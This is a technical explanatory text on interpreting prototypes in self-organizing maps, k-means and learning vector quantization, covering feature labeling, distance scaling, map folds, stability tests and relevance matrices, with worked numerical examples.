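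On a map with 24 units, each flower has 23 such lists, one for each unit it was not assigned to. The list for the second-closest prototype is usually the most useful. In tests on handwritten digits, Kauffmann and colleagues found that the reasons for assigning an image to "0" depended on the alternative. A vertical bar in the middle separated it from "1", and a stroke at the top separated it from "3".

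They also combined all the comparisons into one picture by rewriting k-means as a small neural network and applying an existing explanation method for networks. Unlike a list for two prototypes, the combined picture depends on choices about how to divide the credit, so it needs testing. They tested such pictures by replacing pixels, starting with the most important, and measuring how quickly the evidence for the assignment fell. Their method did better than two simple methods and worse than two slower ones, but the slower ones had an advantage because they used the same reference images as the test.

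With hundreds of features, even one list is too long to read. Rauber and Merkl's *Automatic Labeling of Self-Organizing Maps* describes LabelSOM, a method that picks out a few features for each unit. For every feature, it adds up the differences between the unit's prototype and the items assigned to that unit. The features with the smallest totals become the unit's labels if their values in the prototype are above a small threshold. Without the threshold, a unit of medical papers might be labeled with words that none of the papers contain.

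Researchers tested a method for labeling map units on 48 abstracts from their own department, represented by 482 terms. The units in one corner of the map received labels such as "clinical", "guideline" and "patient", and another group of units received "gait" and "malfunction". These labels are much easier to take in than 482 component planes. But they list what the items in a unit have in common, which may not be what separates them from the items in neighboring units. In a second example, which used animals, every bird has two legs and feathers, so these features describe a duck well but don't distinguish it from a dove.

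### Ranking features with TabSOM

*TabSOM* (Chushig-Muzo, Rodríguez de Cara and colleagues, 2026) uses a map to turn the rows of a table into images that an image classifier can process. The component planes determine where each feature appears in the image. Lines join features whose planes are strongly correlated, and a line lights up when both features have high values in the row.

The trained map also provides a ranking of the features. For the diabetes data, let $A_1(i)$ be the share of people with diabetes whose best-matching unit is $i$, and $A_0(i)$ the same share for people without it. The importance of feature $j$ is

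$$\left|\sum_i A_1(i)\,w_{ij}-\sum_i A_0(i)\,w_{ij}\right|,$$

where $w_{ij}$ is its value in prototype $i$. Suppose there are only two units, with scaled glucose values of 0.4 and 0.7. If 80% of the people with diabetes belong to the second unit and 80% of the others to the first, the importance of glucose is 0.64 − 0.46 = 0.18.

The formula replaces each person with their prototype and takes the difference between the averages of the two classes. A feature would therefore score zero if both very high and very low values were associated with the disease and the averages matched. The ranking doesn't use the image classifier, so it describes the data as the map summarises them and can't explain the classifier's predictions.

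Chushig-Muzo and colleagues compared this ranking with three others on data from 768 people with eight features each. One came from a random forest and another from XGBoost, which both combine many decision trees. The third came from SHAP, a method that divides each prediction among the features. All four rankings put glucose first, and blood pressure and skin thickness near the bottom. The map ranked age second, much higher than the other three did. These results moderately support the method, but the three comparisons are not independent because the SHAP values were calculated from the same random forest.

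For their second tool, they turn each prototype into an image, feed it to the classifier and plot the predicted probability of diabetes against one feature of the prototype. The usual method for drawing such a curve changes one feature while keeping the others fixed, which can create implausible people, such as a 21-year-old with ten pregnancies. Prototypes mostly avoid this because they are averages of similar people. The hit counts also show which parts of the curve are based on little data.

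The drawback is that the other features no longer stay fixed. The curve for blood pressure climbs through almost the full range of predictions, even though blood pressure is near the bottom of all four rankings. Perhaps prototypes with high blood pressure also tend to have higher ages and glucose levels, in which case the curve shows what accompanies high blood pressure rather than how blood pressure affects the prediction.

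TabSOM did well against twelve other methods that turn tables into images for classification. The comparison used the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one. TabSOM came first on the diabetes data, with 0.824, and on the breast cancer data, with 0.991. Chushig-Muzo and colleagues report that it came first or second on every dataset, but it was third on the other two according to their own figures.

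### Maps in a database

Most programs keep the data separate from the map they draw, so a reader who sees an interesting unit has to work out which records belong to it. Martins and Vossen (2026), in *Queryable Self-Organizing Maps*, store the map in the same database as the records. Their system, MapDB, has separate tables for the units, the prototype values, the links between neighbours, the assignments of records to units, and summaries such as hit counts and U-matrix values. One query produces a component plane by returning a row, a column and a value for each unit. Another returns all the records within, say, two steps of a chosen unit.

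This makes it easy to check a prototype against the items it stands for. Martins and Vossen tried this on US census records, leaving income out of the training. The component planes showed older people on the left of the map and younger ones on the right, with higher education toward the bottom. They then retrieved the records from a dense region, one on a strong U-matrix border and one with a high quantization error.

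| Region | Records | Most common income | Main differences from everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 1,332 | Over $50,000 | Higher capital losses, more education |
| Border | 1,425 | Over $50,000 | Higher capital losses, more education |
| High error | 1,665 | Over $50,000 | Higher capital gains, more education |

The queries work, but in this example the people in the three regions have almost the same description, whether a region was chosen by its density or its border. In a second test, on artificial business data, the regions differed more. The dense region contained customers with many orders, while the other two contained customers whose orders were worth less than average.

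Speed is acceptable for moderately sized data. Training took about 7 seconds for 30,000 customers and 20 seconds for the largest artificial dataset. Storing the U-matrix instead of recalculating it sped up queries by a median factor of about 7.6.

### One number for a whole image

Readers sometimes ignore the prototypes and use only the quantization error. Wandeto and Dresp-Langley did this with yearly satellite images of two areas of Las Vegas, the city centre and the residential north, from 1984 to 2008. For each area, they trained a map of 16 colours on the pixels of the 2008 image and then calculated the error for all 25 images.

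The error rose from 0.240 to 0.314 in the city and from 0.151 to 0.262 in the north. The city's error was highest in 2008, the year of the training image, and the north's peaked in 2003 and was almost as high in 2008. This pattern doesn't fit reading the error as the distance between each year's landscape and the landscape the map learned, since that distance should fall over time and be lowest in 2008.

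A better explanation is that the error measures how varied the colours within an image are. Because the neighbourhood never shrank, each prototype remained a blend of its own colours and its neighbours'. Unusual colours therefore stay far from every prototype, even in the image the map was trained on. An image full of roofs, roads and lawns has many more such colours than an image of plain desert.

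This also fits the timing. Developers demolished and replaced much of the city centre between 1990 and 2007. The error had already risen to 0.304 by the start of that period, and then moved between 0.285 and 0.314 without a clear trend. Replacing an old casino with a new one changes the city a great deal but may leave the mix of colours about as varied.

Wandeto and Dresp-Langley relate the error to the growing numbers of residents and visitors. Any two quantities that rise over the same 25 years will tend to be correlated, so the correlation is weak evidence that the error measures human impact. The correlation coefficients they print, 15.70 and 14.20, must be mistakes, since a correlation can't exceed 1. They acknowledge that interpreting the results requires further analysis.

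The error is quick to calculate and could flag an image that deserves a closer look, but it can't show what changed. A pixel that moves away from its closest prototype adds the same amount to the error whether it turns redder or darker, so a new golf course, which would appear red, and a new reservoir, which would appear black, could raise the error equally.

Wandeto and Dresp-Langley publish the yearly errors but not the 16 stored colours, which would be more informative and would take only a few minutes to read. Greenish brown stands for desert and grey for buildings. Counting the pixels assigned to each colour every year would show whether buildings had replaced desert, and roughly how much of it. Because the images are aligned, one could also find the year when a particular spot on the ground went from brown to grey.

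## When does a readable prototype mislead?

The three empty units on the iris map hold believable measurements because an average of real flowers' measurements looks realistic whether or not any real flower resembles it.

### Averages that match nothing

Suppose a row of three units learns from a hundred irises. Fifty have petals 1.5 cm long, about the setosa average, and fifty have petals 4.3 cm long, about the versicolor average. The first unit is the best match for the short petals and the third for the long ones. The middle unit is not the best match for any flower, but the batch formula weights both groups equally when computing its prototype, which therefore has petals 2.9 cm long. No flower in Fisher's table has petals between 1.9 and 3.0 cm.

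A narrower neighbourhood brings the outer units closer to the flowers they represent. If $h$ is 0.5 one step away and 0.06 two steps away, the outer units settle at about 1.7 and 4.1 cm. With $\sigma=0.5$, they come within 0.01 cm of their flowers. The middle unit stays at 2.9 cm in both cases because its two weights shrink by the same factor and the formula divides by their sum.

On very large maps, the final neighbourhood can still be wide, and Kohonen mentions final radii of about a dozen grid spacings. With $\sigma=12$, the neighbourhood weights around a unit add up to roughly $2\pi\sigma^2$, or about 900 times the weight of the unit itself. If the items are evenly spread over the map, a unit's own items contribute about 0.1% of the weight in its prototype. Such a prototype describes a region of the map and can misrepresent the items listed under the unit.

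The remedy takes almost no extra work, because Kohonen's faster version of the batch formula already averages each unit's own items before mixing these averages across the neighbourhood. A program can keep the unmixed averages and print them next to the prototypes, along with the hit counts. An empty unit has no average of its own, so the reader knows to treat it as a gap.

Methods without a neighbourhood can produce a worse kind of empty prototype. A prototype that starts far from all the data may never be the closest one to any item, and a rule that moves only the closest prototype will then leave it at its starting values, which reflect none of the data. Biehl and colleagues call such a prototype a dead unit. Neural gas and the SOM largely avoid the problem because early in training every item moves many prototypes.

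A group of items can also lack a prototype. Suppose a thousand patients have test results spread evenly between 0 and 10, and ten others all have a result of 15. With one prototype for each group, the squared distances add up to about 8,300. Placing both prototypes among the thousand instead lowers the total to about 2,600, so an algorithm that minimises this total will give the ten no prototype of their own. Someone who reads the prototypes as a catalogue of patient types would not learn that the ten exist. The individual distances reveal them, since the ten are more than 7 away from their closest prototype and nobody else is more than 2.6 away.

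### Metres or centimetres

The closest prototype can depend on the units of measurement. Take a person who is 1.70 m tall and weighs 70 kg.

| Prototype | Distance with height in metres | Distance with height in centimetres |
|---|---|---|
| (1.50 m, 70.5 kg) | 0.54 | 20.0 |
| (1.70 m, 71 kg) | 1.00 | 1.0 |

When height is in metres and weight is in kilograms, a height difference of 20 cm counts as 0.2 and a weight difference of half a kilogram counts as 0.5. The map therefore matches a person with a prototype that is 20 cm shorter rather than one whose weight differs by half a kilogram. Both prototypes are readable, but a reader comparing them by eye would choose the second.

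Rescaling every feature to the same variance makes the result independent of the original units, and Kohonen finds that Euclidean distance then works for most practical studies. But rescaling is also a decision about how much each feature should count. In Fisher's table, petal length accounts for 68% of the total variance and sepal width for 4%. After rescaling, each of the four features accounts for 25%.

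This is enough to move flower 51 from k-means prototype B to C, since it was barely closer to B. If we keep the prototypes where they are and divide every difference by the feature's standard deviation, the flower is 1.69 from B and 1.11 from C. Neither assignment is a mistake, because sepal width should get a quarter of the weight for some purposes and much less for others, and we can't determine which from the data.

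Rescaling by range instead of variance gives an outlier a lot of influence. Suppose heights run from 1.50 to 1.90 m and weights start at 40 kg, but a clerk has typed 700 kg instead of 70. The range of weights is now 660 kg, so a 40 kg difference in weight counts the same as a 2.4 cm difference in height.

When features are correlated, Euclidean distance counts the same difference more than once. The *Mahalanobis distance* corrects for this. Petal length and petal width, for example, have a correlation of about 0.96. A flower whose petals are one standard deviation longer and one standard deviation wider than the prototype's has a squared Euclidean distance of 2 on these two features. So does a flower whose petals are one standard deviation longer and one standard deviation narrower. Their squared Mahalanobis distances are about 1 and 50, because long petals are usually wide and very rarely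 narrow. The larger distance is useful if the unusual shape matters, but harmful if it comes from a measurement error. An analyst who is unsure can train maps with several defensible scalings and see which conclusions hold under all of them.

### Folds in the grid

A flat grid can't always lie smoothly in the data. Suppose a row of nine units has to cover a square. One way is to run back and forth, as in this picture of where the units' prototypes lie:

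| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| **Centre** | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| **Bottom** | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Units 1 and 6 have similar prototypes but are five steps apart on the row. Someone who sees only the row would conclude that their items differ a lot. The U-matrix doesn't reveal the fold, because each pair of neighbouring units has prototypes the same distance apart. De Bodt, Cottrell and Verleysen (2002) note in *Statistical tools to assess the reliability of self-organizing maps* that a two-dimensional map of three-dimensional data folds in the same way.

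Topographic error, the share of items whose two closest prototypes are not grid neighbours, detects this kind of fold. In the picture, an item slightly above unit 1 counts as an error because its second-closest prototype is unit 6, while an item slightly to the right of unit 1 doesn't, because its second-closest is unit 2. The measure ignores how far apart the two units are. *A Survey and Implementation of Performance Metrics for Self-Organized Maps* (Forest, Azzag and colleagues, 2020) describes several other measures that address this and other limitations.

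| Measure | What it compares | What it detects | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined error | The path from an item to its closest prototype and on through grid neighbours to the second-closest | Long detours and poor fit | Doesn't separate the two |
| Trustworthiness | Whether neighbours on the map are also neighbours in the data | Different items placed together | Misses similar items placed apart |
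| Neighbourhood preservation | Whether neighbours in the data are also neighbours on the map | Similar items placed apart | Misses different items placed together |
| Topographic product | Distances between prototypes in input space and on the grid | A grid with too few dimensions (negative) or too many (positive) | Can mistake curved data for a badly folded map |
| Topographic function | How far apart on the grid units are when their regions of the data touch | Violations at each range, even in curved data | Gives a curve instead of one number |
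| Class scatter index | How many separate patches of the map each class occupies | Scattered classes | Needs labels |

If adjacent prototypes in the picture are a distance of 1 apart and both items are 0.3 from unit 1, the combined error is 5.3 for the item above and 1.3 for the item to the right. The folded row scores well on trustworthiness, because consecutive units are similar, but poorly on neighbourhood preservation. A reader could therefore infer that units close together on this map are similar, but not that units far apart are different.

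A map that scores well on one measure can score badly on another. Forest and colleagues fitted a row of units to a long rectangular strip in three ways. A winding row had a low quantization error and a high topographic error, while a straight row had the reverse. The third fit, a compromise between the two, scored best only on the combined error. *Effects of a Parametrized Neighborhood Family on the Quality of Self-Organizing Maps* (Cárdenas and Merényi, 2026) varies only the shape of the neighbourhood function and also reports trade-offs between the two kinds of error.

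Scores from different programs may not match, because the programs can handle ties differently. A map puts all of a unit's items in the same place, so an item's five nearest neighbours on the map are often tied with many others. Forest and colleagues mention four ways to handle these ties.

Choosing a better grid can prevent some folds. Kohonen recommends making the grid's sides proportional to the spread of the data along the two directions in which they vary most. Joining opposite edges into a ring or a sphere makes sense for cyclic data. A third grid dimension could remove more folds, but the map would no longer be a flat picture.

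### Would another run give the same map?

The stepwise algorithm presents items in random order and often starts from random prototypes, so two runs on the same data can differ. Some differences are harmless, such as a rotated or mirrored map, but others change which items are neighbours.

Mathematical guarantees for self-organizing maps are scarce. *Theoretical Aspects of the SOM Algorithm* (Cottrell, Fort and Pagès, 2007), a review first published in 1998, identifies only one case with a complete analysis, in which every input is a single number and the units form a row. In this case, if the step size is constant and the neighbourhood function decreases with distance, the prototypes almost surely end up sorted in ascending or descending order.

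Once the prototypes are sorted, they stay sorted. If two prototypes are on the same side of an input, the nearer one moves by at least as large a fraction of its distance to the input as the farther one does, so it remains nearer. Prototypes on opposite sides of the input both move toward it and can't cross.

Under mild conditions on the data, sorted prototypes then converge to a single final arrangement if the step size shrinks at a suitable rate. This can't be directly combined with the first result, on sorting, which requires a constant step size. When the step size shrinks, the review reports only a positive probability of sorting. Both results also assume a fixed neighbourhood, but in practice the neighbourhood shrinks. For inputs with several continuous features, there is no set of orderly arrangements that the algorithm is certain to stay in once it enters.

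The original rule also lacks an *energy function*, a single quantity that training lowers on average. With one, an analyst could train several maps and keep the one with the lowest energy. Cottrell and colleagues cite a proof that no such function exists for the original rule when the inputs vary continuously. The natural candidate is the sum of squared distances from each item to every prototype, weighted by the neighbourhood function. An update lowers this sum as long as every item keeps its best-matching unit, but the sum can jump when an item switches to another unit.

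The jump occurs because the rule selects the closest prototype, regardless of the neighbours that will move with it. Suppose three units in a row hold heights of 150, 160 and 200 cm, and the input is 178 cm. The second unit is closest, at 18 cm. A weighted error can also include the neighbours' squared distances from the input. The middle unit's error gives a weight of ½ to its own squared distance and ¼ to each neighbour's, while an end unit's error gives ⅔ to its own and ⅓ to its single neighbour's. The second unit's error is then 479 and the third unit's is 431, so the third is the better choice for the group.

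Heskes and Kappen (1993), in *Error potentials for self-organization*, choose the best-matching unit by this weighted error and keep the rest of Kohonen's rule. Their version has an energy function but requires more computation. It is also harder to interpret, because an item may no longer be assigned to its closest prototype. To explain an assignment, the analyst must also compare the item with the neighbouring units' prototypes.

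The energy function shows where training can get stuck. Heskes and Kappen consider three units in a row with inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1. The prototypes settle near 1/6, 1/2 and 5/6 in one of six orders, two sorted and four kinked. If the weight between neighbouring units is below about 0.082, all six orders are stable, so a map can stay kinked. Above that value only the sorted orders are stable, which supports the usual advice to start with a wide neighbourhood.

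A recent method from Ubukata and colleagues gives each item its own position on the map, which can lie between units. It minimises

$$\sum_{i,j}p_{ij}\Big(\lVert x_i-w_j\rVert^2+\gamma\,\lVert v_i-r_j\rVert^2\Big)+\lambda\sum_{i,j}p_{ij}\ln p_{ij},$$

where $p_{ij}$ is the share of item $i$ assigned to unit $j$, $v_i$ is the item's position on the map and $r_j$ is the unit's. The first term rewards prototypes close to the data. The second keeps an item's shares on nearby units, and the last spreads them out. Each cycle updates the positions, prototypes and shares in turn, and the total never rises. The prototypes are still weighted averages of data, so they remain as readable as ordinary ones.

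Ubukata and colleagues compared five methods on 16 datasets, scoring each by the average of trustworthiness and the reverse measure. Their method scored best on nine datasets and had an average rank of 1.56, compared with 3.38 for the batch SOM. The differences in score were often small, such as 0.987 against 0.980 on the iris dataset. Every method started from the main directions of the data, so the comparison doesn't show how much the new maps vary between random starts. They may vary, because training can end at different solutions even when the total never rises.

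For ordinary maps, Biehl and colleagues recommend starting the prototypes in the same way and using batch training, which together give the same map every time on the same data. This doesn't show that a new sample from the same source would produce a similar map. De Bodt and colleagues found that the choice of sample affects the result much more than the starting prototypes do.

Their test uses the *bootstrap*, which imitates new samples by drawing items from the original data with replacement. They drew 100 samples from data on the economies and populations of 96 countries and trained a 7 by 7 map on each sample. They then counted how often each pair of countries ended up close together, using only the samples that contained both.

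| Pair | Same unit | Same or adjacent unit | Within two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finland and Ireland | 51% | 92% | 100% |
| Greece and Italy | 0% | 58% | 87% |
| South Korea and Israel | 3% | 31% | 72% |
| Namibia and Uruguay | 0% | 0% | 15% |
| Expected by chance | 2% | 18% | 51% |

Greece and Italy are reliably close but never share a unit, so an analyst shouldn't read much into the line between them. The 31% for South Korea and Israel is too close to chance to count them as reliable neighbours. At a distance of one step, 82% of all pairs differed significantly from chance, either as reliable neighbours or as reliably separate.

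A map of more than 4,000 abalone shells did much worse than the map of countries. Most relations between pairs of shells were indistinguishable from chance, which de Bodt and colleagues attribute to the lack of well-separated groups. Yet a single map of the shells would have looked just as orderly as the map of countries.

### Features that nobody can read

A prototype is only as readable as the features it averages, and the features that are easiest to look at may be the worst for measuring distance. Kohonen warns against raw pixels for this reason. In an 8 by 8 image that is black except for one white column, moving the column one pixel to the right changes sixteen pixels, and the distance between the two images is 4. Either image is only 2.8 from a completely black one, so a black prototype would be a closer match than the same column one pixel away. The average of all eight possible columns,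 a uniform grey square, is closer still, at 2.6.

The warning applies less to images that are already aligned. Ubukata and colleagues trained maps on the raw pixels of handwritten digits, which are centred and similar in size, and the maps preserved neighbourhoods well. For other images, Kohonen suggests features such as colour spectra or Fourier and wavelet coefficients. These features can stay stable when an object moves, but few people can picture an object from its wavelet coefficients.

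The *Encyclopaedia Britannica* map has no readable features because its inputs are random mixtures of word counts. Kohonen's group mapped 115,000 documents, averaging about 490 words, onto a grid of 12,096 units. The mixing cut the size of the prototypes from about 472 million numbers in total to 12 million. It roughly preserves the relative distances between documents, so the map still works. But nobody can recover a prototype's words from the prototype alone, because countless different word lists give the same mixtures.

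People instead read keywords, such as "shark", that an automatic procedure wrote on parts of the grid, and clicking a unit listed its articles. Whales and dolphins were farther from the sharks, and whaling and harpoons were farther still. This is a good way to browse an encyclopaedia, but it explains the documents and not the prototypes. The group had earlier tried a somewhat more readable format, which counted how often words from each category occurred, but dropped it because the categories were not uniquely defined and the random mixing was much faster.

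*Kernel* and *relational* methods store each prototype only as a set of coefficients, so they may have no features to show. Hofmann and Hammer (2013), in *Sparse approximations for kernel learning vector quantization*, write that "interpretability of the models is lost" as a result. To understand one prototype, a person would have to inspect all the items and weigh them by their coefficients.

Hofmann and Hammer tried to restore readability by describing each prototype with a few items. The simplest method replaces the prototype with the closest real item. Another keeps only the ten largest coefficients, and a third builds a short combination by adding the item that helps most at each step. The table shows the percentage of wrong classifications after one standard correction of the similarity tables.

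| Data | Full model | Closest item | Ten largest coefficients | Stepwise combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 945 images of faces | 3.6 | 3.3 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| 204 books, by author | 16.3 | 31.3 | 16.5 | 20.4 |
| 213 proteins | 1.4 | 23.3 | 4.0 | 49.1 |
| 435 voting records | 5.3 | 7.8 | 82.5 | 5.5 |

Every dataset has a short description that works almost as well as the full model, but no method is best for all of them. For the faces, one real photograph can replace each prototype without raising the error. Replacing each prototype with the closest real protein raises the error from 1.4% to 23.3%, so a biologist who studied those proteins would be studying a classifier that behaves differently from the original. Readers can't tell whether to trust a short description unless it is reported with the shortened model's error.

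Schleif, Zhu and Hammer (2013), in *Sparse prototype representation by core sets*, shorten the description before training by dividing each class into groups, finding the smallest ball that encloses each group and keeping the few items that determine the ball. On spam and ordinary email, 31 items in total gave 87.5% accuracy, compared with 89.7% for 369 randomly chosen items. On handwritten digits, 732 items gave 86.8%, compared with 90.4% for 5,600.

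These models are much smaller, but the items that determine a ball lie at its edge and are the least typical members of the group. Schleif and colleagues criticise support vector machines, another kind of classifier, because their parameters are extreme cases that experts find harder to interpret. The same objection applies to the items their own method starts with, although later training can change the coefficients.

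### Too many prototypes

Kohonen's patent map has a million prototypes. Even if they were in plain words, reading them all at one per minute would take about eight years of full-time work. Kohonen's group used the map for search instead. A query for "laser surgery on the cornea" marked the twenty best-matching units within seconds, and the user then read titles and abstracts.

Kohonen says typical maps have between a few dozen and a few hundred units. As a very rough rule, he suggests about 50 items per unit for hit counts to be statistically useful. By that rule, 150 irises support only three units, but Biehl and colleagues used 24, and Ubukata and colleagues used 256 in their comparison, which is more prototypes than flowers. More units can also make labels look better than they are. Forest and colleagues point out that *purity*, the share of items that belong to the most common class in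 their unit, reaches 100% when every item has its own unit.

A map with fewer units is quicker to read, but each unit averages more varied items. For very large maps, Kohonen recommends training a small map first and filling in new units between the old ones. The small map could serve as an overview and the large one could show details, as long as both are arranged in the same way.

Another of Kohonen's methods reduces the number of prototypes needed to describe a single item. It approximates the item by a weighted sum of prototypes, with coefficients that can't be negative and are mostly zero. On his document maps, usually fewer than 1% of the prototypes remained, which means fewer than twenty on a map of 2,000 units. A news article about both company profits and government policy can then be described as a mixture of the two instead of being assigned to whichever prototype is slightly closer.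 Someone can check twenty prototypes to understand one article, but the next article may depend on different ones among the other 1,980.

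## How do prototypes explain a classification?

A prototype classifier gives a new item the class label of its closest prototype. The explanation is that the item is closer to this prototype than to any prototype of another class. To check this, a reader needs only the closest prototype and the closest one with a different label.

A nearest-neighbour classifier works the same way but stores every training item. Biehl and colleagues point out that a single mislabelled item can therefore cause wrong answers in a small region around it. Learning vector quantization (LVQ) avoids this by storing only a few prototypes per class. An item close to the virginica prototype resembles a typical virginica only if training has placed that prototype near typical virginicas.

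### LVQ1

Kohonen's first version, LVQ1, presents one training item at a time and finds the closest prototype. If the two have the same label, the prototype moves towards the item. If not, it moves away:

$$w \leftarrow w+\eta\,\Psi\,(x-w),\qquad \Psi=\begin{cases}+1 & \text{same class}\\ -1 & \text{different class.}\end{cases}$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size. No other prototype moves. Moving towards an item gives the same weighted average as in a self-organizing map. Moving away gives $(1+\eta)\,w-\eta\,x$, which is not a weighted average because one coefficient is negative, although the coefficients still add up to 1.

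Suppose a blood test measures a hormone, and every patient's result lies between 0 and 10. The healthy prototype is at 1 and the sick prototype is at 8. A sick patient with a result of 4 is closer to the healthy prototype, so LVQ1 pushes that prototype away from 4. With $\eta=0.1$, four presentations of this patient have the following effect.

| Presentation | Healthy prototype before | Distance to patient | Healthy prototype after |
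|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 3.30 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 0.37 | 3.63 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 3.99 | −0.39 |

The pushing then stops, because the sick prototype is now closer to the patient, at a distance of 4. But the healthy prototype now has a negative hormone concentration, which no patient could have, even though it is in the right units. In a real dataset, healthy patients would keep pulling the prototype back, so its final position depends on how many patients pull it and how many push it.

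The push did improve the classifier. It moved the boundary between the two classes, which lies halfway between the prototypes, from 4.5 to 3.8, putting the patient on the correct side. LVQ positions prototypes to get such boundaries right, and its rule doesn't require them to be typical of their class. Biehl and colleagues suggest starting each prototype near the average of its class and expect it to end up in a position typical of the class. That is reasonable when the classes are far apart, because few items trigger a push, but pushes are common when classes overlap. An analyst can check whether the prototypes are still typical by printing the average of each class next to its prototype.

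### The generalized LVQ cost

LVQ1 does not minimise any simple cost function. *Generalized LVQ* starts from one. For a training item $x$, let $d^+$ be the distance to the closest prototype of the correct class and $d^-$ the distance to the closest prototype of any other class. The cost of the item is

$$\mu(x)=\frac{d^+-d^-}{d^++d^-},$$

and training lowers the average of this cost over all items.

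The numerator is negative when the classifier is right and positive when it is wrong. The patient above started with $d^+=4$ and $d^-=3$, which gives a cost of 0.14. The four pushes raised $d^-$ to 4.39 and lowered the cost to −0.05.

The denominator keeps the cost between −1 and 1 and makes it relative to the size of the distances. An item at distances 1 and 3 has a cost of −0.5, while an item at distances 10 and 12 has a cost of −0.09, although the gap is 2 in both cases. Saralajew, Holdijk and Villmann (2020) explain in *Fast Adversarial Robustness Certification of Nearest Prototype Classifiers for Arbitrary Seminorms* that the difference is divided because training on the plain difference can be unstable.

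Every item now moves two prototypes. The correct one moves towards it and the closest wrong one moves away, even if the classifier already had the right answer. The slopes of the cost show how strongly it responds to each distance:

$$\frac{\partial\mu}{\partial d^+}=\frac{2d^-}{(d^++d^-)^2},\qquad \frac{\partial\mu}{\partial d^-}=-\frac{2d^+}{(d^++d^-)^2}.$$

For the item at distance 1 from the correct prototype and 3 from the wrong one, the derivatives of the cost function with respect to these distances are 0.375 and −0.125. The function is three times as sensitive to the correct prototype as to the wrong one, so repulsion is weaker for items that the classifier already places well. But repulsion never disappears, and generalized LVQ doesn't guarantee typical prototypes either.

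### Learning which features count

Rescaling gives every feature the same variance, but some features separate the classes better than others. *Matrix relevance LVQ* learns this from the labels. It replaces the squared Euclidean distance with

$$\delta(x,w)=(x-w)^{\top}\Lambda\,(x-w)=\sum_{i}\sum_{j}(x_i-w_i)\,\Lambda_{ij}\,(x_j-w_j).$$

The *relevance matrix* $\Lambda$ has one row and one column for each feature. An arbitrary matrix could produce negative distances, so the method sets $\Lambda=\Omega^{\top}\Omega$ and learns $\Omega$. The distance is then the squared length of $\Omega(x-w)$, which can't be negative. Training adjusts both the prototypes and $\Omega$, usually with smaller steps for $\Omega$, and rescales $\Omega$ so that the diagonal of $\Lambda$ adds up to 1.

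A diagonal entry $\Lambda_{ii}$ is the weight of feature $i$ on its own, and an off-diagonal entry $\Lambda_{ij}$ is the weight of the pair of features $i$ and $j$. For example, a matrix for two features might have 0.5 in both diagonal positions and 0.4 in both off-diagonal ones.

| Item compared with the prototype | Diagonal part | Off-diagonal part | $\delta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unit higher on both features | 1.0 | +0.8 | 1.8 |
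| One unit higher on the first, one lower on the second | 1.0 | −0.8 | 0.2 |

A positive off-diagonal entry makes two deviations count more when they go in the same direction, and a negative entry does so when they go in opposite directions.

Biehl and colleagues used relevance learning to train a classifier on the iris data set, with one prototype per species. In the resulting relevance matrix, petal length and petal width have the largest diagonal entries, and the most important off-diagonal entry is the one for that pair. Relevance learning weights a deviation only according to whether it separates the species, whereas the Mahalanobis distance takes into account how common the deviation is.

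Diagonal entries are comparable only if the features have the same scale. If height is measured in centimetres instead of metres, for example, its entry must be 10,000 times smaller to give the same distance. Biehl and colleagues rescaled all four iris features to unit variance before training.

After training, a few directions in input space usually account for most of $\Lambda$. This limits overfitting and lets the analyst plot the data along the two strongest directions. If a single direction $u$ dominates, the relevance of feature $j$ is $u_j^2$. *Discriminative Subspace Emersion from learning feature relevances across different populations* (2025) applies this method and compares it to a linear support vector machine, which separates two classes with a flat boundary. The squared coordinates of the vector perpendicular to that boundary play the same role as relevances. Unlike the support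 vector machine, which reduces the task to one direction, a relevance matrix can hold several.

### Prototypes and relevances have to be read together

A relevance has no sign, so it measures how important a hormone is but not whether high or low values indicate disease. Comparing the two prototypes, the obvious way to find out, can give the wrong answer.

For prototypes $b$ and $c$ of different classes, the evidence for $b$ is

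$$\delta(x,c)-\delta(x,b)=2\,(b-c)^{\top}\Lambda\left(x-\frac{b+c}{2}\right).$$

This is the earlier feature-by-feature comparison with $\Lambda$ inserted. It is still linear in $x$, so each feature makes an exact contribution. But each feature's weight now comes from $\Lambda(b-c)$, which mixes the differences between the prototypes across features.

Suppose the sick prototype is 1 unit higher than the healthy one on a first test and 0.5 higher on a second, and that the diagonal entries of $\Lambda$ are both 0.5 and the off-diagonal entries are −0.4. The weights are then 2 × (0.5 − 0.2) = 0.6 and 2 × (−0.4 + 0.25) = −0.3. So a higher result on the second test counts as evidence of health, even though the sick prototype has the higher value, because the classifier relies mostly on the difference between the two tests. A reader can see this from the weights, which take one matrix multiplication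 to compute, but not from the prototypes or the diagonal of $\Lambda$.

It is unclear how often the two readings differ in practice. In *Interpreting Hybrid AI through Autodecoded Latent Space Entities*, Veen, Hadjichristodoulou and Biehl (2024) trained the classifier on a network's compressed version of handwritten digit images. For pairs of digits, they compared the dominant direction of $\Lambda$ with the difference between the prototypes, and translated both directions back into pictures. The cosine similarity, where 1 means the same direction, was 0.97 for 0 against 1 but only 0.54 for 4 against 5.

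The learned distance also changes how prototypes move. Biehl and colleagues give the step as $\eta\,\Psi\,\Lambda(x-w)$, so a prototype no longer moves straight towards an item. For example, an item of the same class might be 1 unit higher than the prototype on the first feature and equal to it on the second. With the matrix that has 0.4 off the diagonal and $\eta=0.1$, the prototype moves by 0.05 on the first feature and by 0.04 on the second, although it already matched the item on the second. Even attraction can therefore move a prototype outside the range of the data.

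### Correlated features

When features are correlated, many relevance matrices describe the same classifier. The extreme case is a measurement that appears twice in the data. If an item deviates from a prototype by $t$ on one copy, it also deviates by $t$ on the other, so the four matrix entries for the two copies affect the distance only through their sum.

| Relevance of copy 1 | Relevance of copy 2 | Each off-diagonal entry | $\delta$ |
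|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | $t^2$ |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | $t^2$ |
| 121 | 100 | −110 | $t^2$ |

All three matrices produce the same distances for every item, but the first makes copy 2 look useless, and the third makes the measurement look more than a hundred times as important as it is.

If the data never vary along some direction $v$, adding any multiple of $v$ to a row of $\Omega$ changes $\Lambda$ but none of the distances. Real features are rarely exact copies of each other, but strong correlation has nearly the same effect. For example, the rescaled petal measurements have a variance of 1.96 along the direction in which both increase and 0.04 along the direction in which one increases and the other decreases. These measurements therefore provide very little evidence about what weight the second direction should have.

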